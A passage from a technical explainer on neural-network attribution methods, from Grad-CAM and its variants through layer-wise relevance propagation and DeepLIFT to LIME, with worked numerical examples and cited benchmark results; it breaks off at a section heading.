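In the example, each cell of A¹ reaches the logit through an average over four cells and a class weight of 2, so its slope is 2/4 = 0.5. The slope for each cell of A² is 1/4 = 0.25. All slopes within a map are equal, so averaging leaves them unchanged, and the result is

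Grad-CAM = 0.5 × A¹ + 0.25 × A² = [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]]

This map is the CAM with every value divided by four, so the two look identical once the software rescales them for display. Its cells add up to the logit of 2.5.

Grad-CAM applies a ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that leaving it out raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. This supports using the ReLU to locate objects, but the ReLU also removes evidence against the prediction. If the second class weight were −1, the logit would be 1.5, and the map before the ReLU would be [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]]. The ReLU would set the −0.5 to 0, so the scores would add up to 2 instead of 1.5.

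Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, including the answers of a model that takes questions about pictures. One such model answered "red" when asked the colour of a fire hydrant. The Grad-CAM map for "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

Grad-CAM also exposed a bias in a network that Selvaraju and colleagues had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. In the training images, which came from a search engine, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training images by gender, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which supports that interpretation.

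### What averaging hides

The slopes within a map can differ if the last maps feed directly into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each cell. Suppose the slopes for A¹ are [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], while those for A² are still 0.25 everywhere. The top left cell contributes 4 × 1 = 4 to the logit and the bottom right cell contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, for a total of 4.5 if the layer has no bias. But the slopes for A¹ average zero, so Grad-CAM gives that map a weight of zero and returns [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]]. The heatmap highlights only the bottom right cell, which supplied a ninth of the logit, and omits the top left cell, which supplied the rest.

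Averaging the slopes can also highlight cells that don't contribute to the network's output. If a map is [[4, 4], [0, 0]] and its slopes are [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the average slope is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both top cells a score of 1, even though the top right cell contributes nothing.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a simple repair. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own slope and only then adds up the maps:

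HiResCAM = (∂y/∂A¹) ⊙ A¹ + (∂y/∂A²) ⊙ A² + …

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example with mixed slopes, this gives [[4, 0], [0, 0.5]], which is exactly what each cell contributed.

If a network ends in one fully connected layer, its logit is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a bias. The slope for each cell is its weight, so each product of slope and activation is one of the terms in that sum. Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap for networks with global average pooling before that layer. These networks include the widely used ResNets and DenseNets, so the averaging flaw doesn't arise at their last convolutional layer.

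The guarantee no longer holds once a network has a second fully connected layer, as VGG-16 does. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to feature maps, so saturation becomes a problem again. If the later layers computed the two-neuron function f from two cells with activations of 1, both slopes would be zero and HiResCAM would return an empty map. Integrated Grad-CAM deals with saturation by adding up scores along a path, much as integrated gradients does. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, this requires extra gradient computations and makes the result depend on the path.

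Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on everyday photographs, using two networks for which HiResCAM is exact. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions in all 20 object classes. Even so, they overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects than HiResCAM's did (31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other), so a localisation test would have ranked the less faithful method first. Crowd workers who saw 250 pairs of maps side by side judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes.

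The difference could matter in medicine. In two chest CT examples, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scans.

### Other ways to weight the maps

Grad-CAM++ addresses another criticism of Grad-CAM, that it neglects small or repeated objects. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively respond to parts of the object. If each responding cell has a slope of 1, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region almost vanishes from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ discards negative slopes and multiplies each positive one by a coefficient meant to even out the differences between the weights.

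In practice the coefficient barely changes the maps' relative weights. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplified the formula that most implementations use to 1/(2 + S), where S is the slope multiplied by the sum of the map's activations. For the three imagined maps, this gives much more even weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. But when they ran VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs, S was usually close to zero and the coefficient close to 1/2, and a constant coefficient leaves the weights in their original proportions of 15 to 4 to 2. They also object that the derivation treats the coefficients as constants, although the coefficients depend on the activations. The formula is also unstable when S is close to −2, and a few coefficients exceeded 500,000. Lerma and Lucas attribute the better results reported for Grad-CAM++ mainly to the fact that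 it drops negative slopes.

LayerCAM also drops negative slopes, but it multiplies each activation by the slope at its own cell, as HiResCAM does. The table shows how the four methods score an activation of 4 in a map with the mixed slopes from the earlier example. The activation contributes 4 to the logit where the slope is 1 and −4 where the slope is −1.

| Method | What multiplies the activation | Score when it contributes 4 | Score when it contributes −4 |
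|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average slope of the map | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the map's positive slopes | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| LayerCAM | Slope at that cell, if positive | 4 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | Slope at that cell | 4 | −4 before the final ReLU |

Grad-CAM++ gives evidence against the class the same positive score as evidence for it, because it uses one positive weight for the whole map.

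*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Grad-CAM assigned the largest weight to a feature map covering an animal's head, yet that map raised the class score least when only the region it highlighted was visible. Score-CAM uses this kind of test, rather than gradients, to set the weights. It enlarges each feature map to image size, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the regions where the map is active stay visible. The network then classifies the masked photograph. The more the class score exceeds that of a baseline image, the larger the map's weight.

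This avoids saturation because it compares two outputs instead of measuring a slope. But it still assigns one weight to each map, so it cannot represent a map that counts for the class in one place and against it in another. It also needs one forward pass per map, or 512 for a network with 512 final maps. Eshghi and colleagues report that a later version for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, uses gradients to select the most promising maps and runs about eight times faster.

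Score-CAM is a white-box method because it makes its masks from the network's activations, but it sets their weights much as a black-box method would, by changing the input and reading the output. Wang and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM and with RISE, a black-box method that uses random masks. They hid half the pixels in each of 2,000 photographs according to each method's map and measured how far VGG-16's confidence fell. A smaller fall means that the visible half contained more of what the network needed. The average drop was 47.8% for Grad-CAM, 47.0% for RISE and 31.5% for Score-CAM. In this test, masks made from activations had a large advantage over random masks, but gradients had none. The test favours Score-CAM, however, because Score-CAM also chooses its weights by masking photographs and reading the class score.

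### From cells to pixels

Each cell in a 14 by 14 grid over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels covers 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this coarseness is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Interpolation makes the enlarged heatmap look smooth but adds no information.

Each cell also depends on much more of the image than the square it covers in the heatmap. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a cell can receive information from an area 196 pixels wide, most of the photograph. Heatmaps are drawn on the assumption that each cell's evidence came from roughly the matching position. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", though it adds that convolutional networks do preserve local information from layer to layer. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore covers only the cells of the last feature maps, not the pixels underneath.

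Earlier layers have finer grids, but they respond to edges and textures that many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects less accurately the earlier the layer in AlexNet and VGG-16. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) also shows noisier Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps in the early stages of a ResNet. However, it reports that its own method, BagCAMs, can locate objects satisfactorily from intermediate layers.

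In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues combine maps from several layers, taking the rough position from the late layers and fine detail from the early ones. Guided Grad-CAM gets its detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, so it has that method's faults too. Some recent methods sharpen the map with a second model, such as the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects. Eshghi and colleagues warn that the result then partly reflects the second model's knowledge of object boundaries. A map sharpened this way does not necessarily explain the classifier more precisely.

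### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into patches, often in a 14 by 14 grid, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token take in information from all the others. Many of these models add a class token, which collects information from the patches and produces the logits. A patch token in a late layer may contain information from anywhere in the image, so the assumption that position is preserved holds less well than in a convolutional network.

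Attention weights show how much the class token draws from each patch, but not whether that information raised or lowered the logit. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, combine attention with gradients in a method called BiCAM. For each patch, BiCAM multiplies the information the patch offers to the class token by the gradient of the logit with respect to the class token and by the attention weight, then sums these products over the selected layers. BiCAM has no ReLU, so patches can receive negative scores. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" marks the elephant as positive and the zebra as negative, and the map for "zebra" reverses the signs. Su and Luo caution that a negative score describes the effect of a tiny change and doesn't predict what would happen if the patch were absent.

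The choice of layers matters here too, and the best choice depends on the measure. Su and Luo tested a 12-layer transformer on photographs with outlined objects. They measured how well the maps overlapped with the objects, and how much more the model's performance dropped when they removed high-scored patches first than when they started with low-scored ones.

| Layers used | Overlap with the object | Removal score |
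|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |

Higher is better in both columns. Su and Luo used the last eight layers, which gave the best overlap, although using all 12 gave a slightly better removal score. They also chose how strongly to smooth the attention weights, and their setting gave an overlap of 0.370 and a removal score of 0.463. Stronger smoothing lowered the overlap to 0.206 but raised the removal score to 0.490.

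## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit itself among the features. It works back from the output one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, until the shares reach the pixels. HiResCAM does something similar for the last feature maps only. The result can depend heavily on the rule the user chooses for splitting a share. For the two-neuron network f at (1, 1), one common rule gives each feature 0 and another gives each 0.5.

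### Passing the logit back

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They call a neuron's share of the logit its relevance, R. After an ordinary forward pass, the output neuron gets a relevance equal to the logit. From there back to the pixels, the relevances in every layer must add up to the same total:

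F(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾

This is conservation, applied to every layer (l) and not just to the input.

The basic rule splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, and the contributions and the bias add up to zⱼ. Input i then receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Most neurons feed several others, so a neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all of them.

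Conservation alone would allow many other ways to split a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and −1. The basic rule gives them 3 and −1. Splitting by absolute size would give them 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2, but the second input would get positive relevance despite its negative contribution. Bach and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind and consider it unrealistic for many classification problems. They define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy.

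One experiment applied the basic rule to a network that classifies handwritten digits. For a picture of a 2, the map for the class "6" was positive on the lower part of the digit, which the two digits share, and negative on the upper arc, which a 6 lacks. The negative scores outweighed the positive ones, in line with the network's negative score for "6".

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

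At (1, 1), the first neuron of f contributes 2 to the output and the second contributes −1, so their relevances are 2 and −1. The first neuron has no bias and both features contributed equally, so each feature receives 1. The second neuron's value of 1 is the sum of 1 from each feature and −1 from the bias. Each feature therefore receives (1/1) × (−1) = −1, and the bias receives (−1/1) × (−1) = 1. Each feature's total is 1 − 1 = 0, so the attribution is (0, 0) and the bias receives the entire output of 1.

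Gradient times input also gives (0, 0) here, and in a ReLU network the two methods always agree. To see why, suppose that neuron j's relevance equals its activation times gⱼ, the slope of the logit with respect to that activation. This is true at the output, where the activation is the logit and the slope is 1. If the neuron's ReLU is on, its activation equals zⱼ, and the basic rule gives input i

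(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × zⱼgⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

If the ReLU is off, the neuron passes back neither relevance nor gradient. Adding the shares from all neurons gives xᵢ a relevance of xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ, so the relevance of xᵢ is also its value times its gradient, and the same holds at each layer down to the pixels.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) extend this result in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They prove that gradient times input gives the same result as the LRP rules used in transformers if certain quantities in the network are treated as constants during the backward pass. Their implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a dedicated LRP toolbox.

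The basic rule therefore has the same saturation problem as gradient times input, and it needs no more access to the network than computing the gradient does. Only LRP's other rules use the weights and activations in a way the gradient does not.

### Rules for different layers

The basic rule can become unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 has contributions of 3 and −2.99, which total 0.01, it passes back 300 and −299. The epsilon rule avoids this by adding a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. This loses some relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

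The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With zⱼ⁺ as the total of the positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ as the total of the negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign, the rule is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, where α + β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only positive contributions. A negative β also gives negative scores to inputs that lowered the neuron's activation. The newer gamma rule keeps both signs but gives extra weight γ to the positive contributions.

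The table shows what each rule does with a relevance of 2 and contributions of 3 and −1.

| Rule | Scores for the two inputs | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 and −1 | Mainly as a starting point |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2 and −0.67 | Fully connected layers, language models |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 and 0 | Convolutional layers |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 and −2 | Convolutional layers |
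| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 and −0.73 | Convolutional layers, vision transformers |

Users often combine rules in one network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the final fully connected layer of its tissue classifiers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. The reasons for such combinations are largely empirical. In deep image networks the gradient becomes noisy, and so does the epsilon rule, which is nearly the same as the gradient. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that vision transformers have this problem but language models show no visible noise, possibly because text consists of discrete units. They use the gamma rule only for vision transformers, and γ has to suit the model and the dataset.

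For f at (1, 1), the rule that keeps only positive contributions avoids the zero result. Only the first neuron contributes positively to the output, so it receives the full relevance of 1 and the second receives none. The rule then splits the first neuron's relevance equally between the two inputs, giving (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result, but this rule requires neither a baseline nor a series of gradient computations.

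But the match depends on how the network is built. In the equivalent version of f, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)), the outer ReLU gives 0 at (1, 1), so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output layer's bias. The positive-only rule assigns all the relevance to that bias and returns (0, 0), while integrated gradients still returns (0.5, 0.5). This is a fault only if the attribution should describe the network's outputs rather than its internal calculations.

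The layer that receives the pixels often needs a rule of its own. Activations that come out of a ReLU are never negative, and zero means that a neuron is off. A pixel value of zero may instead mean black, and software often rescales pixels so that some are negative. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) provides a rule for pixels with a lowest possible value lᵢ and a highest possible value hᵢ. It replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ with

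xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

and splits the relevance in proportion to the result. Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative; otherwise each is zero. Take a black pixel with a value of 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a weight of −2. The basic rule gives it nothing, because 0 × (−2) = 0. The pixel rule counts a contribution of 0 − 0 − 1 × (−2) = 2, because a white pixel in that place would have lowered the neuron's total by 2. This is how LRP can highlight a black ball on a white background, which gradient times input cannot do. For inputs with no fixed range, another rule splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values.

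### The deep Taylor justification

Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind these input rules, is an attempt to derive LRP's rules from a single principle. It uses the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby point. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point x̃, then

F(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ(x̃)

and each term can serve as a feature's score. The root point acts as a baseline. Ideally, it is a version of the picture with the object removed and everything else unchanged.

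Bach and colleagues had considered applying a Taylor expansion to the whole network at once. But the nearest root point may look identical to the original picture, so the difference between them would explain little. Deep Taylor decomposition instead applies the expansion to each neuron separately, with its own root point.

Under the positive-only rule, the first neuron of f has a relevance of 1 when x₁ + x₂ is 2, so we can write its relevance as 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂). With (0, 0) as the root point, each feature has a slope of 0.5 and differs from the root by 1, so each scores 0.5, as it does under the positive-only rule. But if inputs can be negative, (1, −1) is also a root, and it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The theory therefore needs a good reason for choosing one root point over another.

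*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) argues that the theory doesn't supply one. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to gradient times input. If they depend on the input, a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. The study also found that the root points lie outside the input's linear region (the area in which the same ReLUs are on), although the Taylor argument assumes that they lie inside it. For example, f outputs 1 throughout the region around (1, 1), so it has no root there.

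This criticism makes the derivation weak evidence that the positive-only rule gives good maps, though it doesn't show that the maps are bad. The case for any particular LRP rule therefore has to come from experiments.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, resembles LRP but explains the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on a baseline, called the reference. It runs the network on both and records how much each neuron's activation changes. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers in proportion to these changes. Biases cancel because they are the same in both runs, so the scores add up exactly to the difference in output.

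When the input to f changes from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first neuron's output rises from 0 to 2, and each feature contributes 1. The second neuron's sum before the ReLU rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1. The output changes half as much as the sum, so each feature contributes 0.5. The output layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, so each feature's total contribution is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

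DeepLIFT handles saturation with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients may need hundreds of gradients. It also avoids the jump that gradient times input produces for a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At x = 10.1 with a reference of 0, DeepLIFT's score is 0.1, the same as the output. Like integrated gradients, however, it needs a baseline that is difficult to choose.

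This version of DeepLIFT, called the Rescale rule, can still hide interactions between features. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) can be written as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 3), the Rescale rule attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates a neuron's positive and negative contributions and averages their effects over the order in which they are added. It attributes 0.5 to each feature, which matches the Shapley values.

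### Why transformers need new rules

The rules so far assume that a layer adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple activation function, but transformers also use operations that don't fit this pattern. Attention uses a function called softmax to turn comparisons between tokens into positive weights that add up to one. It then multiplies activations called values by these weights and adds up the products. Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their spread to keep them at a steady scale. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations in these models.

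AttnLRP has a rule for each of the three operations.

| Operation | What goes wrong with the older rules | AttnLRP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Its outputs are positive even when all inputs are zero | Gradient times input, with the rest of the relevance treated as absorbed by a bias |
| Product of two activations | Each factor receives the full relevance, so the total doubles | Half to each factor |
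| Normalisation | Almost all the relevance disappears | Treat the divisor as a constant and pass the relevance on unchanged |

If all N inputs to softmax are zero, each gets a weight of 1/N. A rule that enforces full conservation must then assign relevance to inputs with a value of zero, and the next step back divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues tested two such rules on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, using a question about an article on Mount Everest. The scores reached about 10¹⁵ in magnitude, and the map looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

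AttnLRP's softmax rule gives input i a relevance of xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is the softmax output for that input and Rᵢ is the relevance of that output. For inputs of 1 and 0, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27, and the remaining 0.73 counts as absorbed. With inputs of 10 and 0, the first input would receive less than 0.001 because softmax is saturated. This loss is less serious within attention, because the product rule has already assigned half of the relevance to the values.

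Relevance propagation fails at normalisation layers for a different reason. Doubling all the inputs of such a layer leaves its outputs practically unchanged, so the inputs multiplied by their slopes add up to almost zero. Treating the divisor as a constant solves this, as *XAI for Transformers* had already proposed. That paper also treated the attention weights as constants, which sends all the relevance through the values. The result is stable, but it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

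AttnLRP also assigns a score to every neuron inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on Phi-1.5, a small language model. The model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and one of the neurons most relevant to that answer responded to text about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model answered that the bears live in a candy store. A black-box method could not have found these neurons, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

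*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's product rule can give different scores for identical functions. If a network computes x × y × z by first multiplying x and y, then z gets half of the relevance and x and y get a quarter each. If it multiplies y and z first, x gets half instead. The paper also finds that LRP agrees better with the effect of removing each token when the relevance bypasses softmax, as in the older method. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the sequence. The better version also seems to depend on the model. In a grammar test by Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3, but the version with constant attention weights did better on GPT-2.

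### HiLRP and the maps that add up to zero

Many recent vision transformers use operations that AttnLRP doesn't cover. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows, shifts the windows between layers and merges neighbouring patches. EfficientViT replaces softmax with a product that takes less compute. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) show in *HiLRP* that the attention and patch-merging steps of such models can be broken down into four types of operation, each with its own rule.

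| Type of operation | Examples | HiLRP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Merging patches, convolution | Gamma rule |
| Product of two activations | Attention weights times values | Treat one factor as constant and send all the relevance through the other |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, normalisation layers | Treat the divisor or gate as a constant |
| Rearrangement | Cutting the image into windows, shifting them | Move each score along with its activation |

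If every step conserves relevance, a chain of steps does too, so a new arrangement of the four types needs no new derivation. For example, merging four patches is a rearrangement that lines up their activations, followed by a linear map.

For attention, HiLRP uses the older method, which holds the attention weights constant. In a comparison by Nishankar and colleagues, this method retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule, but AttnLRP's rule located objects better on a standard vision transformer.

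They also tested AttnLRP on these newer networks without adding the missing rules. The software then uses ordinary gradients instead, and a single normalisation layer that lacks a rule can force the total relevance to zero without raising an error. The table gives the sum of the pixel scores as a fraction of the logit; this fraction should be 1. The pointing score is the share of 100 images in which the highest-scored pixel fell on the object.

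| Network | AttnLRP, sum of scores | AttnLRP, pointing score | HiLRP, sum of scores | HiLRP, pointing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP's scores added up to zero on four of the five networks, yet the highest score in its maps still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of the images. This can happen because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. Checking only where the highest scores fall would therefore not reveal that the map no longer accounts for the prediction.

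Localisation was also an easy test on these images because the objects were large and central. On two other localisation measures, every attribution method did worse than a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, which depends on neither the image nor the network.

HiLRP's sums are far from 1 as well. Nishankar and colleagues prove conservation for the operations between tokens, but the gamma rule in the first layers changes the total, and on EfficientViT-B1 only 13% of the logit reaches the pixels. Even a sum near 1 wouldn't prove that the scores are right. The researchers separately compared HiLRP with estimated Shapley values for image segments. On EfficientViT-B2 the rank correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin and PVT the difference between the two methods was within the noise. The comparison didn't include the AttnLRP maps that add up to zero, so it doesn't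 show whether those maps also rank the segments less accurately.

### The price of custom rules

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but someone has to work out a rule for every operation in the network. HiLRP reduces this work with four rules, but they don't suit every network. None of them handles MobileViT-v2 well, because it normalises activations across the whole image, and HiLRP had its lowest rank among the methods on that network. State-space models, which process a sequence step by step instead of using attention, would need a fifth rule. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) had to adapt LRP separately for one such family in *MambaLRP*.

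*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) uses even smaller building blocks. It propagates relevance through the graph of basic operations that the software already records for computing gradients, so it needs rules for those operations rather than for each kind of layer.

Even with a complete set of rules, users must choose some settings. On every network, HiLRP's localisation depends on the setting γ, and on EfficientViT-B2 the total relevance grows sharply as γ approaches zero. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that the map therefore depends partly on a choice that the theory doesn't determine. By contrast, two black-box methods, LIME and RISE, ran on all ten networks in their benchmark without any rules for the networks' internal operations.

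## The black-box methods: LIME, SHAP and LEMNA

A black-box method hides parts of an input, measures how the model's output changes and turns those changes into scores. It also works on models that are not neural networks. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence.

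The choice of summary alone can change the scores completely. Take the two-neuron network f at (1, 1) again, and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. A mask says which features to keep. There are only four masks, and the outputs are

f(1, 1) = 1, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(0, 0) = 0.

Testing all four reveals everything that removal can show about this prediction. Even so, each feature's score can range from 0 to 1 depending on which of the methods below is used.

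### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and scores it by how far the output falls. On photographs, it slides a blank square across the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a square 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 queries for a 224-by-224-pixel image. For f at (1, 1), occlusion gives both features 0, because either one alone keeps the output at 1.

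Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, hides many regions at once. It fills a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to image size and shifts it by a random distance. Multiplying the photograph by this mask darkens the hidden parts. After N masks, the score of pixel p is the average output, weighted by how visible the pixel was each time:

S(p) = Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p) / (N × E[M])

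Here I is the image, Mᵢ is the i-th mask and E[M] is the average mask value. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another image classifier, but some maps were still noisy.

Both masks that keep x₁ make f output 1, so x₁ scores 1, and x₂ scores 1 for the same reason. A third feature that f ignored would score 0.75, the average output over all masks. Therefore, only the differences between scores within a RISE map are informative.

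### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the masked outputs and uses its coefficients as the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Draw random masks and query the model on each masked input.
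3. Give each mask z a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the masked input is to the original.
4. Fit a linear surrogate g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps part i and 0 if it removes it.

The surrogate minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the sampled masks, f(z) is the model's output on the masked input and Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K nonzero coefficients, so that a person can read the result. They choose the K parts with lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit those parts by weighted least squares.

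*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) explains that the standard software for images works slightly differently. It draws 1,000 masks, flipping a coin for each patch to decide whether to hide it, and fills each hidden patch with its average colour. It then uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients but keeps them all, and usually displays the five patches with the highest positive scores.

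If all four masks of f have equal weight, the least-squares fit is g(z) = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so each feature scores 0.5. The surrogate is off by 0.25 at every mask, including the full input, where it predicts 1.25. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits, because a linear model may not describe a highly nonlinear one even near the input.

With the image software's default proximity weights, the scores fall to about 0.001 each. The mask that removes both features has a weight of only 0.0003, so the one output that differs barely affects the fit. These weights are meant to keep the explanation local, but here they bring back the saturation problem of the plain gradient. The effect is milder with 50 patches, because a random mask then hides about half of them, so most masks have weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

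Sampling can cause the same failure. If LIME draws ten masks of f at random, there is a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that none removes both features. Every output is then 1, and the fit returns the degenerate explanation (0, 0). More queries help, but the masks that change the output become rarer as more features are redundant. If any one of ten features is enough to keep the output at 1, only the mask that removes all ten changes it. That is one mask in 1,024, and there is a 38% chance that 1,000 random masks don't include it.

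Even when the explanation isn't empty, another run can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in the fitting. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of masks grows. But their bound on the number of masks needed is too loose to be useful in practice, because at the default settings it contains a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷.

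LIME can still reveal what a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME gave some of its highest scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

### Superpixels and other groups

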